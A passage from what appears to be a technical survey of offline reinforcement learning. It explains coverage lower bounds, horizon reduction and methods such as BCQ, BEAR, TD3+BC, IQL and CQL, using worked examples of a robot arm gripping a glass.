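Dylan Foster and colleagues closed that loophole by requiring a coverage coefficient of at most 16 over every policy. They also gave the learner just two candidate Q-functions, which include the correct one for each policy. Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) entries in the log to find a near-optimal policy, where S is the number of states. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of data is enough for all such problems. This settled a conjecture from Chen and Jiang's 2019 paper, *Information-Theoretic Considerations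 in Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*, in which the data include states that no policy can reach. These states would be irrelevant to a robot that could practise, but offline they create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. A real log contains only states that something reached, so the paper has a second theorem for data from a mixture of policies. The number of entries needed is then at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities:

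S^(1/3) / (log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ))

This result is weaker than it looks when coverage is good. The middle term is only 4 at C = 64, the smallest coefficient the theorem allows, but it reaches a million at C = 640.

Fitted Q iteration has guarantees if the function class is also *complete*, meaning that computing new targets from any function in the class gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break this property, so a more flexible network may not satisfy it. Both papers construct worst cases showing that broad data and a suitable network don't guarantee success, though a typical robot task may be far easier.

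### What limits performance on ordinary tasks

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to find what limits offline RL performance. A policy can fail because its Q-values are wrong, because training derives a poor policy from good Q-values (a failure of *policy extraction*), or because the policy generalises badly to the states it meets after deployment.

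To separate the first two, they used methods that finish training the value function before training the policy. They could then vary the amount of data for each stage independently and see which one improved the result. They compared three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy, across eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs:

- *Weighted cloning* (AWR) copies logged actions, with more weight on those that have high Q-values.
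- *Constrained gradient* (DDPG+BC) moves the policy up the slope of the Q-function, with a penalty for leaving the logged actions.
- *Sampling* (SfBC) draws several actions from a clone of the log and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The table shows selected average scores. The value method is either IQL, which estimates the best achievable values using only logged actions, or SARSA, which estimates the values of the behaviour policy. The tasks use different scales, so scores are comparable only within the same task.

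| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | Constrained gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data (IQL) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data (SARSA) | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Hopper, medium data (IQL) | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Arm controlled from images (IQL) | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Large ant maze (IQL) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze (SARSA) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the exploratory walker data, changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing the value method made almost no difference. The constrained gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, all except the image-controlled arm. Weighted cloning can only blend actions that are in the log, and a few entries can dominate its training, since an entry with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e².

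The large ant maze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal, is the clearest counterexample. The route is long, the reward comes only at the goal, and the data is suboptimal. No extraction method produced a good policy from the SARSA values there, so value learning was the bottleneck.

To examine the third possible cause, Park and colleagues trained IQL policies offline on six D4RL tasks, then let them keep learning through practice. As the policies practiced, they measured how far each policy's actions were from a near-optimal expert's in the training states, in states from held-out logged trajectories, and in the states the policy itself visited. In many environments, practice reduced this error only in the visited states. The error in those states was also the best predictor of performance.

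Park and colleagues concluded that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as possible on logged states. The flat errors suggest this, but they show only that practice did not improve the policy on those states, and the errors could have been high throughout. As the group acknowledges, the measure can also make a policy look inaccurate for choosing a different but equally good action.

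A separate, cleaner test compared two clones trained on the same ant-maze data, one with the robot's ordinary x and y coordinates and the other with each coordinate converted into 32 smooth signals. The conversion is reversible, so both clones had the same information. Their errors were nearly identical on the training and held-out states, but differed substantially in the states they visited, as did their success. Neither clone used a value function, so bad Q-values could not have caused the difference.

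One remedy is to record a wider range of states, even at the cost of worse actions. Another is to adjust the policy while it runs. After the policy proposes an action a, a method called OPEX changes it to

a + β∇Q(s, a)

where ∇Q is the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest and β sets the size of the step. Park and colleagues report that this improved performance on many of their eight test tasks. It still depends on the critic's slope being right in an unfamiliar state, which is risky when the critic has inflated the values of unlogged actions.

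### Long tasks remain hard with a billion records

The ant maze result suggested that value learning becomes the bottleneck again when a task is long. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on four very hard OGBench tasks. A robot arm had to move eight cubes in one task and solve button puzzles of two sizes in two others. In the fourth, a simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze. The team generated up to a billion log entries per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

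They deliberately removed most of the problems described so far. The policies received exact states instead of images, and the test excluded goals that might require going beyond the data. They also checked coverage by showing that data from the same collection scripts was good enough for near-perfect results on versions with fewer objects.

None of the four standard methods, which included cloning, solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the eight cubes. Enlarging one method's networks up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks, but the method still did not master them.

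A simpler experiment points to bootstrapping. In a simulated combination lock, each state has one correct action that moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered the lock evenly, so there were no unlogged actions to overrate. Ordinary Q-learning uses one logged reward and then an estimate. The alternative, an *n-step target*, adds up n logged rewards before it uses an estimate:

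r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (estimated value after n steps)

Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but with n = 64 the Q-values were much closer to the truth, and performance fell less as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. The error recursion from the previous section explains why. The experiment had no discounting, so if each target adds an error of 0.01, the total can reach about 41 after 4,096 one-step targets, but only 0.64 after 64 targets of 64 steps each.

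On the four robot tasks, longer targets often helped a great deal, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that moves towards it. SHARSA, the group's own method, combines longer targets with a split policy. It uses a policy cloned from the log to propose subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and uses a second cloned policy to reach it. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, though they did not master them all.

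This is consistent with the 2024 study, which found the same weakness in its own long maze. However, the remedy has a drawback when the data is poor. An n-step target includes whatever the operator did during those n steps, so if the operator fumbles the glass halfway through, the fumble lowers the value of the good approach before it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such methods assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments.

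Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct small problems in which learning from short segments must fail, even with unlimited data. In one, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With eleven greedy steps and a penalty of 100, the return is 11 within the segment but −89 in total, which is worse than the 0 a patient policy would earn.

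The proof applies to learners that discard everything beyond the segment. Nidadala and Guthi include short-horizon targets among their examples, but the n-step targets in the 2025 study end with an estimate of all later reward. The penalty can therefore still lower the estimated value of the greedy action, as long as the state records that the agent has been greedy. The counterexample is a serious concern for methods that truncate the return, but much less of one for SHARSA.

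Wibault and colleagues accept the case for shorter horizons and argue that splitting the policy into two levels can also improve coverage. Suppose the optimal policy spends 10 percent of its time at each of two similar corners in a maze, while the log has 0.1 percent of its entries at the first and 19.9 percent at the second. The worst ratio of the optimal policy's share to the log's share is 100. If the lower-level policy treats both corners as the same situation, both shares are 20 percent and the ratio falls to 1. They report better results than both undivided policies and earlier two-level ones on tasks with many state variables. The gain depends on the corners being alike, since a policy that treats a dry floor and a wet one as the same would learn the wrong movement for one of them.

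## How methods keep a policy close to its data

If a robot's log contains only gentle grips, an offline method has to steer the policy away from squeezing a glass hard without any record that this breaks it. Some methods restrict the actions a policy may take, while others avoid computing values for unlogged actions. Still others compute those values but lower them, or train a model of the robot's surroundings and penalize the policy where the model is uncertain. Any of these methods can make the robot ignore an unusual action that would have worked.

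### Restricting the policy's actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) alongside their 2019 hopper experiments. BCQ trains a generative network on the log to take a state and produce actions like those logged in that state. When the gripper's fingers are on either side of the glass, the network produces gentle grips, and BCQ uses the Q-function only to choose among them.

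In each training step, BCQ takes a log entry and generates n candidate actions for the next state s′. A small extra network shifts each candidate by at most Φ towards higher Q-values. Two critics then estimate the value of every shifted candidate, and the target is

r + γ max [λ × (lower estimate) + (1 − λ) × (higher estimate)]

where the maximum runs over the n candidates. A λ close to 1 penalises candidates on which the critics disagree. Once deployed, the robot generates candidates in the same way and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

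With one candidate and Φ = 0, BCQ is behavioural cloning. With unlimited candidates and a Φ that spans the whole range of actions, it is ordinary Q-learning, which can pick the hard squeeze again. Fujimoto and colleagues tested settings between these extremes on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this expert, while cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly.

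BCQ has more trouble when good actions are a small minority. In 2019 tests, Kumar and colleagues found that it often did about as well as cloning on data from a half-trained policy and failed on data from a random one. They argued that BCQ is stricter than necessary because it implicitly keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those in the log.

Suppose operators used ten grip forces equally often, and only one of them holds the glass. A policy that must match those frequencies uses the right force only 10 percent of the time, even if its Q-values are perfect. A *support constraint* forbids only actions whose frequency in the log is below some threshold. A threshold of 5 percent allows all ten forces, so the policy can use the right one every time. It still forbids the hard squeeze, which never appears in the log.

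### How many policies to allow

Kumar and colleagues worked out what the choice of constraint costs in Theorem 4.1 of the same paper. Let Π be the set of policies the constraint allows. After many rounds of training, the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

γ / (1 − γ)² × [C(Π) × δ + ((1 − γ) / γ) × α(Π)]

The coverage coefficient for the allowed policies, C(Π), equals 1 if the only allowed policy is the one that produced the log. δ is the worst new error under any allowed policy, averaged over the logged states. α(Π) is the most that limiting the next action to Π could change a target if the Q-values were exact.

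Allowing more policies raises C(Π), because some of them go where there is little data, and it can also raise δ. Allowing fewer policies raises α(Π), because the set may no longer contain a good one. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 90 × C(Π) × δ + 10 × α(Π). The table illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers.

| Allowed policies | C(Π) | δ | α(Π) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close copies of the operator | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
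| any action above a frequency threshold | 3 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| any action at all | 20 | 0.01 | 0 | 18 |

No attempt with the glass can earn more than 1, so a bound of 18 is no guarantee at all.

Kumar and colleagues built the BEAR algorithm on this analysis. Exact frequencies are hard to estimate for continuous actions, so BEAR draws a few actions from the policy and a few from the log, and computes the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how different the two sets are. With only four or five samples, MMD behaves roughly as if every action within the log's range were equally common, so it approximates a support constraint.

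For each target, BEAR samples several actions from the policy at s′, scores them with the same mix of low and high critic estimates as BCQ, and uses the best score. It then updates the policy to raise the lowest of the critics' Q-values while keeping the MMD below 0.05. Replacing MMD with KL divergence, which compares probabilities, reduced performance on medium-quality data, even after the KL version was tuned by hand.

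BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training, and the paper gives no rule for when to stop it. The group also warned that constraining actions can be overly conservative when the log comes from a mixture of policies.

### A one-line penalty

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the generator and the sampling. Their method, TD3+BC, takes TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and adds a cloning penalty to the policy's objective. The policy π is trained to maximise

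λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action. The penalty for actions between −1 and 1 is at most 4 per dimension, while Q-values might be in the thousands, so λ is set to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values in the batch.

To train the critics, the algorithm in *SelfBC* (2024) adds a little clipped random noise to the policy's action at s′ and uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target. It then updates the policy by gradient ascent on the objective above.

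The penalty's effect is easy to calculate for a single action dimension. Let −1 be the weakest grip and 1 the hardest, and suppose the operators average −0.6. If the Q-function is a straight line with slope g, the best action under the objective is

−0.6 + λg / 2

With λ = 2.5 and a critic slope of 0.2, the policy grips at −0.35, slightly harder than the operators. But if the critic's estimate rises linearly from 1 at the operators' grip to 3 at full force, the slope is 1.25 and the policy grips at 0.96, close to full force. The penalty discourages actions that differ from the data but doesn't forbid them, so a large enough error in the critic can outweigh it.

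On the D4RL walking tasks, TD3+BC matched the best method Fujimoto and Gu compared it with, in under half the training time. Without the cloning penalty, it scored very poorly on everything except some of the random logs. The constant that sets the Q-function's weight relative to cloning was 2.5. Changing it to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but scores began to fall on some tasks at 1 and at 4.

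A squared penalty has another problem when the log contains two good ways to do a task. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the glass, and half the operators steer left around it (−0.8) while the other half steer right (0.8). The average penalty is smallest at 0, midway between the two, which sends the gripper straight into the bottle. Only the Q-function can prevent the collision, and it may be unreliable at 0 because no operator went straight.

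### Flow and diffusion policies

Much recent work addresses this averaging problem with a more flexible policy. *Diffusion* and *flow* policies turn random numbers into an action in a series of small steps, much as image generators produce pictures. Some random starts lead to a left turn and others to a right turn, so the policy can reproduce both without averaging them. Training still combines a Q-value term with a cloning term, as in TD3+BC.

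The drawback is that a single action can take many passes through the network, which slows both training and the robot. In *Moment Matching Q-Learning*, Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026) train a network to jump between any two stages of the transformation, so it can produce an action in one step or a few. They use MMD, the measure used in BEAR, to make a long jump end with the same distribution of actions as a shorter one. They report D4RL scores comparable to or better than those of other methods, with less computation.

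A model that copies the logged behaviour more accurately also reproduces its mistakes more accurately. If a third of the operators collide with the bottle, a perfect flow model of their behaviour will collide with it a third of the time, so the policy still depends on the Q-function to avoid those actions.

### Learning only from logged actions

All the methods so far still evaluate the critic on actions that the policy or a generator has produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, which evaluates the critic only on actions in the log.

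The simplest way to keep value estimates within the data is to build each target from the next action the operator took. Unlogged actions then can't inflate the target, but the resulting values describe the operators' average behaviour, including their mistakes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) instead estimates how good the better logged actions are. It trains a second function, V(s), with a squared error weighted by τ when the logged action's Q-value is above V(s) and by 1 − τ when it is below. This makes V(s) an *expectile* of the logged actions' Q-values, which is their average when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest of them as τ approaches 1.

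The table shows V(s) for a state where some logged grips are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The best logged grip is worth 1 in every row.

| Share of grips worth 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

IQL therefore undervalues a state whose good action is rare, even though it applies no explicit penalty. Raising τ helps, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it makes optimisation harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a τ of 0.7 as balancing the use of the best observed actions against the risk of being misled by noise in a small sample. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for the ant mazes, where stitching matters more.

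In each training step, IQL first moves V(s) towards the expectile of the logged actions' Q-values, then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). Keeping the two functions separate prevents IQL from overvaluing an action that sometimes succeeds by luck. The rim grip holds the glass half the time, so it is worth 0.5, but an expectile with τ = 0.9 applied directly to its outcomes would value it at 0.9. IQL avoids this by averaging over outcomes when it fits Q and applying the expectile only across actions.

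The policy is trained by weighted cloning, which gives each logged action a weight of exp(w × (Q − V)), where w sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. In the row where 10 percent of grips are good, with τ = 0.9 and V = 0.5, setting w = 3 gives the good grips a weight of about 4.5 and the bad ones about 0.22. A policy that can represent both kinds of grip then picks a good one 69 percent of the time. At w = 10, it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time, even though the software caps the weights at 100.

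Kostrikov and colleagues showed in a small U-shaped maze that repeated updates help. The log contained one optimal route and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. A method that only evaluated the logged behaviour estimated values that fell to nearly zero a short distance from the goal. IQL's values and policy were both close to optimal.

IQL's policy can still take actions that are not in the log. Kostrikov and colleagues used a bell-shaped distribution over actions, which has a single peak. When the log contains both left and right turns, the fitted peak can fall between them, where the bottle is. The critic also remains unreliable away from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (Oh and Lee, 2025) compared logged actions from the medium hopper log with actions drawn uniformly at random. IQL's critic gave the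 random action the higher value 36 percent of the time, against 38 percent for TD3+BC.

Those errors do not harm weighted cloning, which never uses the affected values. But *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) also describes extracting IQL's policy with an objective like TD3+BC's. That objective, a constrained gradient, did best in most of the 2024 comparison by Park and colleagues. It can improve on the logged actions, but only by relying on the critic where the critic has no data.

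*Return-conditioned sequence models* do not estimate values at all. The best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as predicting the next action from past states, past actions and the return still to come. During training, that return is what the logged attempt went on to earn. At deployment, the user enters a high return and the model outputs the actions that tended to precede it. These models have no Q-values to inflate, but they also have no way to pass value from one trajectory to another, so they are weak at stitching. In the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, the Decision Transformer scored 67.6 on the medium hopper log, slightly above IQL's 66.3. It scored 0.0 on all four medium and large ant mazes, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. Conditioning on returns can also teach the model to repeat lucky actions, because it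 cannot distinguish a rim grip that happened to hold from a good decision.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, puts no constraint on the policy and changes the critic instead. In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues added a term to the critic's training loss, which becomes

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) of logged actions] + ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)²

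The sum runs over all possible actions, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value. Minimising this loss lowers the Q-values of whichever actions currently have high ones and raises the Q-values of the logged actions. The setting α controls how strongly it does this.

Suppose the log shows only the gentle grip, which has a Q-value of 1, and the network assigns 3 to the hard squeeze. The smooth maximum puts 88 percent of its weight on the squeeze. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, one step on the bracketed term alone lowers the squeeze from 3 to 2.12 and raises the gentle grip from 1 to 1.88. The ordinary squared error then pulls the gentle grip back towards its target of 1. The squeeze has no such target, so it keeps falling until it is well below the gentle grip. In a real network, changing one value also shifts the others, so the values don't follow this pattern as neatly.

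Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value. This guarantee applies to the average over the actions the policy takes, so the values of individual logged actions can still be too high. A stricter variant without the upward push keeps every Q-value from exceeding its true value, but underestimates more. The basic proofs assume a table of values and a log that gives every action some probability, though the paper extends the result to some kinds of function approximation. In the comparison that included the 26 trillion overestimate on the hopper log, CQL's predictions were below the actual returns on all three tasks, while BEAR tended to overestimate.

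### The price of a rare good action

CQL's penalty can be very large for actions that are in the log but uncommon. Kumar and colleagues showed that a version of CQL which pushes down the policy's own actions is equivalent to maximising the return estimated from the log minus α times a divergence, added up over the states the policy visits. In each state, the divergence is

Σ π(a|s) × (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

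where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and β(a|s) is how often the log shows it in that state. If the policy always takes the same action, π is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, and the sum reduces to 1/β − 1.

Suppose a firm grip is worth 1, the only other logged grip is worth 0.5, and α = 0.05. The last column of the table gives the best policy under the penalised objective if the policy can mix the two grips.

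| Frequency of the firm grip, β | Divergence if the policy always uses it, 1/β − 1 | How often the best penalised policy uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 6% |

If the firm grip has a frequency of 0.01 in the data, always using it scores 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −3.95, so the better grip looks far worse than the mediocre one. The KL divergence for the same choice would be only log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, compared with 99. A support constraint with a threshold below 1 percent would not penalise the choice at all.

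Some caution about rare actions is reasonable, because a few records can mislead. But the uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so the estimated value of an action with a frequency of 0.01 is about ten times as uncertain as that of an action with a frequency of 1, not 99 times. The divergence also doesn't depend on the size of the log. Ten thousand recorded firm grips would leave little doubt about their value, but if they made up 1 percent of the log, the divergence would still be 99. Kumar and colleagues point out that a larger log needs a smaller α to guarantee the lower bound, so the natural remedy is to lower α, but a single α still applies to every state, including those with very few records.

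CQL is also harder to run than you would expect from its formula. With many action dimensions, it has to estimate the smooth maximum from samples, and the estimate becomes noisy. Fujimoto and Gu found that performance dropped sharply on many tasks when they removed CQL's secondary implementation changes, such as its different network size and a warm-up phase of pure cloning. CQL took over four hours to train for a million steps, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC.

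### Taking the lowest of several estimates

A critic ensemble penalizes an action in proportion to the spread in its networks' value estimates. The networks start from different initial weights and train on the same log, and the training target uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates should be close together for the gentle grip, which has thousands of records, and far apart for the hard squeeze, which has none. Unlike CQL's divergence, this penalty can shrink as records of a rare action accumulate.

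How much this helps depends on how much the networks disagree. Suppose ten networks give the squeeze an average value of 3, with independent, normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 1, the lowest estimate averages about 1.5, so the policy still prefers the squeeze to the gentle grip, which has a value of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, the lowest estimate averages about −0.1, and the policy avoids the squeeze.

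The networks' errors are often not independent, which is why even twenty networks overestimated the hopper's return. EDAC, a 2021 method, makes the networks more diverse.

### Training on noisy copies of logged actions

Oh and Lee's 2025 method, PANI, gives the critic explicit targets for unlogged actions. It takes a logged action a, adds random noise to get a different action a′, and trains Q(s, a′) towards

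(target for a) − (distance between a and a′)²

On the scale used earlier, the gentle grip is at −0.6 and the hardest squeeze is at 1, so the squared distance between them is 2.56. If the gentle grip's target is 1, the critic learns a value of about 1 − 2.56 = −1.56 for the squeeze, instead of the 3 it might otherwise have extrapolated.

Noise injection removed most of the overestimation in the tests. On the medium hopper log, the critic rated 38 percent of random actions above logged ones with TD3+BC, but under 4 percent with TD3 and noise injection. With IQL, the share fell from 36 to 4 percent. Across nine walking datasets made up wholly or partly of medium-quality data, TD3 with noise injection averaged 90.2, against 72.1 for TD3+BC and 88.7 for the best diffusion-based method in the comparison. Noise injection added about 3 percent to TD3's training time. At least on these benchmarks,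 the results weaken the case for slow generative policies.

Too little noise leaves distant actions without targets, so they can still be overrated, while too much blurs the differences between logged actions and can itself cause overestimation far from the data. Oh and Lee mix small and large amounts of noise to make the method less sensitive to this choice. They recommend more noise for expert logs with little variety and less for varied logs, but acknowledge that choosing the level is difficult when the policy can't be tested. The method also assumes that value falls with distance from the data. That assumption correctly lowers the estimated value of the hard squeeze, but it would also lower the estimate for a better grip that nobody had tried.

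### Penalising an uncertain model

Model-based methods first learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. The policy can then practise inside the model, where its mistakes do no physical damage. However, it may learn actions that succeed only because the model is wrong.

MOPO, which Yu and co-authors introduced in 2020, counters this by training several models and replacing the predicted reward with

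r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

where u measures the models' uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. In each training step, the policy starts from a logged state and acts for a few steps inside the models. The algorithm stores the predicted transitions with their reduced rewards, and an ordinary off-policy method learns from them together with the log. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that disagreement between models is the usual stand-in for uncertainty, because exact calculation is generally intractable.

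The penalty fails when the models are wrong in the same way. If firmer grips held the glass better throughout the log, every model may predict that a hard squeeze holds it best. Their predictions match, so u is close to zero, and the policy learns to squeeze hard for a reward of 1.

Prediction errors also accumulate. If each predicted step adds 1 millimetre of error and enlarges the existing error by 10 percent, the predicted gripper position is off by about 6 millimetres after five steps and by more than a metre after fifty. Many methods therefore keep their simulated runs short, but Ni and colleagues cite recent evidence that sufficiently long runs can reduce overestimation. The critic's estimate enters only at the end of a run, multiplied by γ once for each step before it. With γ = 0.99, an inflated estimate keeps 90 percent of its weight after 10 steps but only 37 percent after 100. Longer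 runs therefore depend less on the critic and more on the model, and which of the two is more accurate depends on the task.

### Returning to familiar states

Most of these methods control which actions the policy takes in logged states, but have little effect once it drifts away from those states. Fujimoto and Gu found signs of this when they ran each trained policy for ten episodes. For every offline method they tried, a policy's worst episode could score far below its average, while policies trained online were much more consistent. They suspected that the offline policies were reaching unfamiliar states.

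In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained CQL and TD3+BC on a HalfCheetah log, ran each policy for 50,000 steps, and compared the states the policies reached with those in the log. Both policies tended to reach states outside the log, and many of these had very low values.

The SCAS method trains the policy to return to familiar states. It slightly displaces a logged state, lets the policy choose an action there, and uses a dynamics model to predict the next state. The policy's loss grows with the distance between this prediction and the state that followed in the log, and logged steps that led to higher-value states count for more. For example, if a gripper is a centimetre to the left of its usual path, the policy learns to move it back towards a useful part of that path. The model predicts only one step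 ahead, so errors don't build up as they do in long simulated runs. On the HalfCheetah log, the policy stayed almost entirely among familiar states. But the training covers only small displacements, so it may not help an arm that has been knocked far off course.

### Whether a policy that can adapt needs less caution

Ni and colleagues question whether staying close to the data should be the main goal. They accept the case for conservatism when a policy will not change after deployment, because it cannot correct an overestimate of an action's value. But robots and language models increasingly keep learning from experience after offline training, or at least adapt to recent events. If offline training has cut a useful action's probability to almost zero, the policy may never try it and so never learn that it works.

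The right amount of caution depends on whether the policy has memory. Suppose the arm has to grip twenty identical glasses. The logged grip earns 0.5 on average. An untried grip has a 30 percent chance of earning 1 every time and a 70 percent chance of earning 0 every time. A frozen policy has to commit to one grip, and the logged grip has the higher expected total, 10 against 6 for the untried one. A policy with memory can try the new grip once and then keep whichever is better, for an expected total of 12.65.

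The position paper proposes training for this kind of behaviour from the start. A *Bayesian* approach considers many models of the world that are consistent with the log and trains the policy to do well on average across them. Since the policy's input doesn't identify which model it is in, it learns to test an uncertain action when the information should gain more reward than the test loses, and to change course if the test goes badly. A pessimistic method given the same models would penalise actions whose outcomes they disagree on.

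The evidence for this is still limited. According to Ni and colleagues, earlier studies of adaptability mostly used very simple decision problems or modified versions of existing tasks, and few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves after deployment. They also acknowledge that overestimation becomes a problem again when training is less conservative, and that some conservatism may still be necessary.

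Whether a test is worthwhile depends largely on the penalty for failure. In the example above, a failed grip earned nothing. If it broke the glass instead, for a reward of −10, trying the other grip once would lower the expected total from 10 to 5.65, so even the policy with memory should use the logged grip.

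## What suboptimal and narrow data do to each method

An accurate log can still be hard to learn from if the operators were clumsy, were working on another task, or did the same thing every time. The methods in the previous section all tie the policy to the log in some way, so poor behaviour in the log can limit how well the policy performs. Plain cloning is the most vulnerable because it ignores the rewards that distinguish good recordings from bad ones.

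### Two failed routes through a maze

A robot starts at point S in a small maze. It can go left along a dry corridor or right along one with an oil spill, where slipping gives a reward of −1. Both corridors lead to the same junction, J. Going east from J leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 1, and going west leads to a dead end, where the attempt stops with no reward. The log contains two attempts, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

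| Attempt | Route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, on to J, west | 0 |
| 2 | right, on to J, east | −1 + 0.81 = −0.19 |

The first attempt never reached the goal, and the second lost more reward in the oil than it gained by reaching the goal. Parts of the two attempts can be combined into a good route, left and then east, which earns 0.81.

Q-learning finds the new route by working backwards. At J, east is worth 1 and west is worth 0. The target for any step that arrives at J uses the larger value, so the dry corridor gets a value of 0.9, although the only robot that drove along it reached the dead end. Going left at S is then worth 0.81 and going right is worth −0.19. Every action on the new route is in the log, so a policy constraint would allow the route.

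A clone goes left half the time and east half the time. It takes the good route in one attempt out of four, by chance, and its average return is −0.095. Cloning only the better recording, which is the first one, is worse in one respect, because the robot then drives into the dead end every time.

Stitching depends on the two routes meeting at J. If they passed on either side of a pillar without touching, the robot would need one unlogged step to cross between them, and a constraint on actions might forbid it. In *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore constrain outcomes instead. Their method, ODAF, allows an unfamiliar action if it leads to a state in the log, and they report better stitching on maze benchmarks. They call such outcomes safe, but they mean only that the states are familiar, so a step into the oil spill, which is also in the log, would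 count as safe.

### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

The maze favours Q-learning because both recordings are bad. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked whether Q-learning can also outperform cloning when the recordings come from an expert, the case where cloning is the natural choice.

Their analysis assumes a finite number of states S and a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, as in tasks where the robot simply succeeds or fails. H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of log entries. C is the coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, which is 1 if the log comes from that policy. The offline algorithm subtracts a penalty from each reward, and the penalty shrinks as records of that state and action accumulate. Leaving out constants and logarithms,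 the return lost relative to the optimal policy is at most

cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

The table applies these to an invented task with 1,000 states and H = 100.

| C | Log entries | Bound for cloning | Bound for offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1.01 | 1 million | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 1.01 | 100 million | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100 million | 50 | 0.05 |

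With a perfect log, cloning has the better guarantee, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on SH/N in the worst case. But the first term in the bound for cloning does not depend on N. If the log deviates even slightly from optimal behaviour, more of the same data does not remove the loss, because the clone converges to the operator's behaviour. These are upper bounds, and a real clone may do much better.

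C can exceed 1 even if the expert never errs, for example when the robot starts from different positions after deployment than it did during recording.

The second condition that favours offline learning is a small number of *critical states*. A state is non-critical if many different actions are nearly as good as the best one. While the arm is still approaching the glass, almost any movement in roughly the right direction will do, and only the grip has to be exact. A clone tries to copy the operator's precise movements throughout, while a method with rewards only has to rule out bad movements, which takes less data. Kumar and colleagues prove that a policy-constraint method does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, when an attempt contains about one critical step on average. The proof assumes that the log visits states as often as the optimal policy does and holds enough examples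 of every action in each state. It does not cover a cliff path, where every step is critical.

The paper also considers cloning methods that use rewards. Filtering keeps only the best recordings, which leaves less data. Another approach estimates the Q-values of the logged behaviour and improves the policy once. This would solve the maze above, but it would fail if S also had an exit worth 0.5 and only one visit in ten to J continued east. Under the logged behaviour, J would then be worth 0.1 and going left would be worth 0.081, so the improved policy would take the exit. A second round would start from a policy that always turns east at J, so going left would be worth 0.81 and the new policy would head for the goal. According to the paper's theorem, repeated improvement likewise helps when good actions are rare in the log and the task is long.

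### Noisy data against expert data

The 2022 paper claims that offline reinforcement learning on noisy, suboptimal data can beat cloning on the same amount of expert data. Noisy data contains mistakes and recoveries, which are missing when an expert never errs, and the rewards indicate which recoveries worked.

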